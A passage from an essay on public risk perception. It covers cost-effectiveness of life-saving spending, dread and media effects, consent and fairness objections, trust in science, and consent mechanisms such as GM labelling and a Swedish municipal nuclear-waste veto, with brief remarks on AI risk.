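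Such priorities can lead to many avoidable deaths. At $5 million per life saved, spending $50 million on radiation protection saves ten people. If road safety measures could save a life for $500,000, the same money would save 100, so choosing radiation protection would leave 90 more people dead.

News coverage may also distort people's judgement. Between 1978 and 2013, people's ratings of skiing moved 1.4 points towards "kills many at once" on the seven-point scale, although most skiing deaths still occur one at a time. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that widely reported avalanches may partly explain the change.

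Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, replied to Zeckhauser and Viscusi that people want more than to save the most lives. The sociologist Bronislaw Szerszynski, in *Emerging technologies and risk*, argues that people may legitimately care whether a risk is familiar, voluntary and fairly shared. He adds that some objections have nothing to do with physical harm. A person may oppose a technology because it concentrates power in a few companies, and a lower estimate of deaths does not address that objection.

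Starr himself did not think that adding up harm was enough. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he observed that from an individual's point of view, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, even though the total number of days lost is the same.

The role of trust is less clear. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* finds that general trust in people and institutions has only a marginal influence compared with trust in science. If so, a regulator with a good reputation may not reassure people who doubt that scientists understand the technology well enough.

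Both readings are partly right, and they call for different responses. Information can correct someone who mistakenly thinks a reactor can explode like a nuclear bomb. But someone who knows the accident figures and objects that nobody asked her before building the plant isn't making a factual mistake. Dread is a mixed case, because it can make people exaggerate a rare disaster but also reflects the possibility of an enormous accident, which a short record of deaths leaves out. That makes public concern about AI easier to defend than public concern about GM food, where a catastrophe is much less plausible.

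Governments can often respond to a lack of consent without overstating a technology's danger. Since 2022, American law has required disclosure on many GM foods, which lets shoppers avoid them, though the evidence gives little health reason to do so. In Sweden, the municipality of Östhammar could legally veto a plan to bury the country's used nuclear fuel there, but its council voted in 2020 to accept the plan. A local veto would be of little use against a self-improving AI system, because the people at risk could live anywhere.
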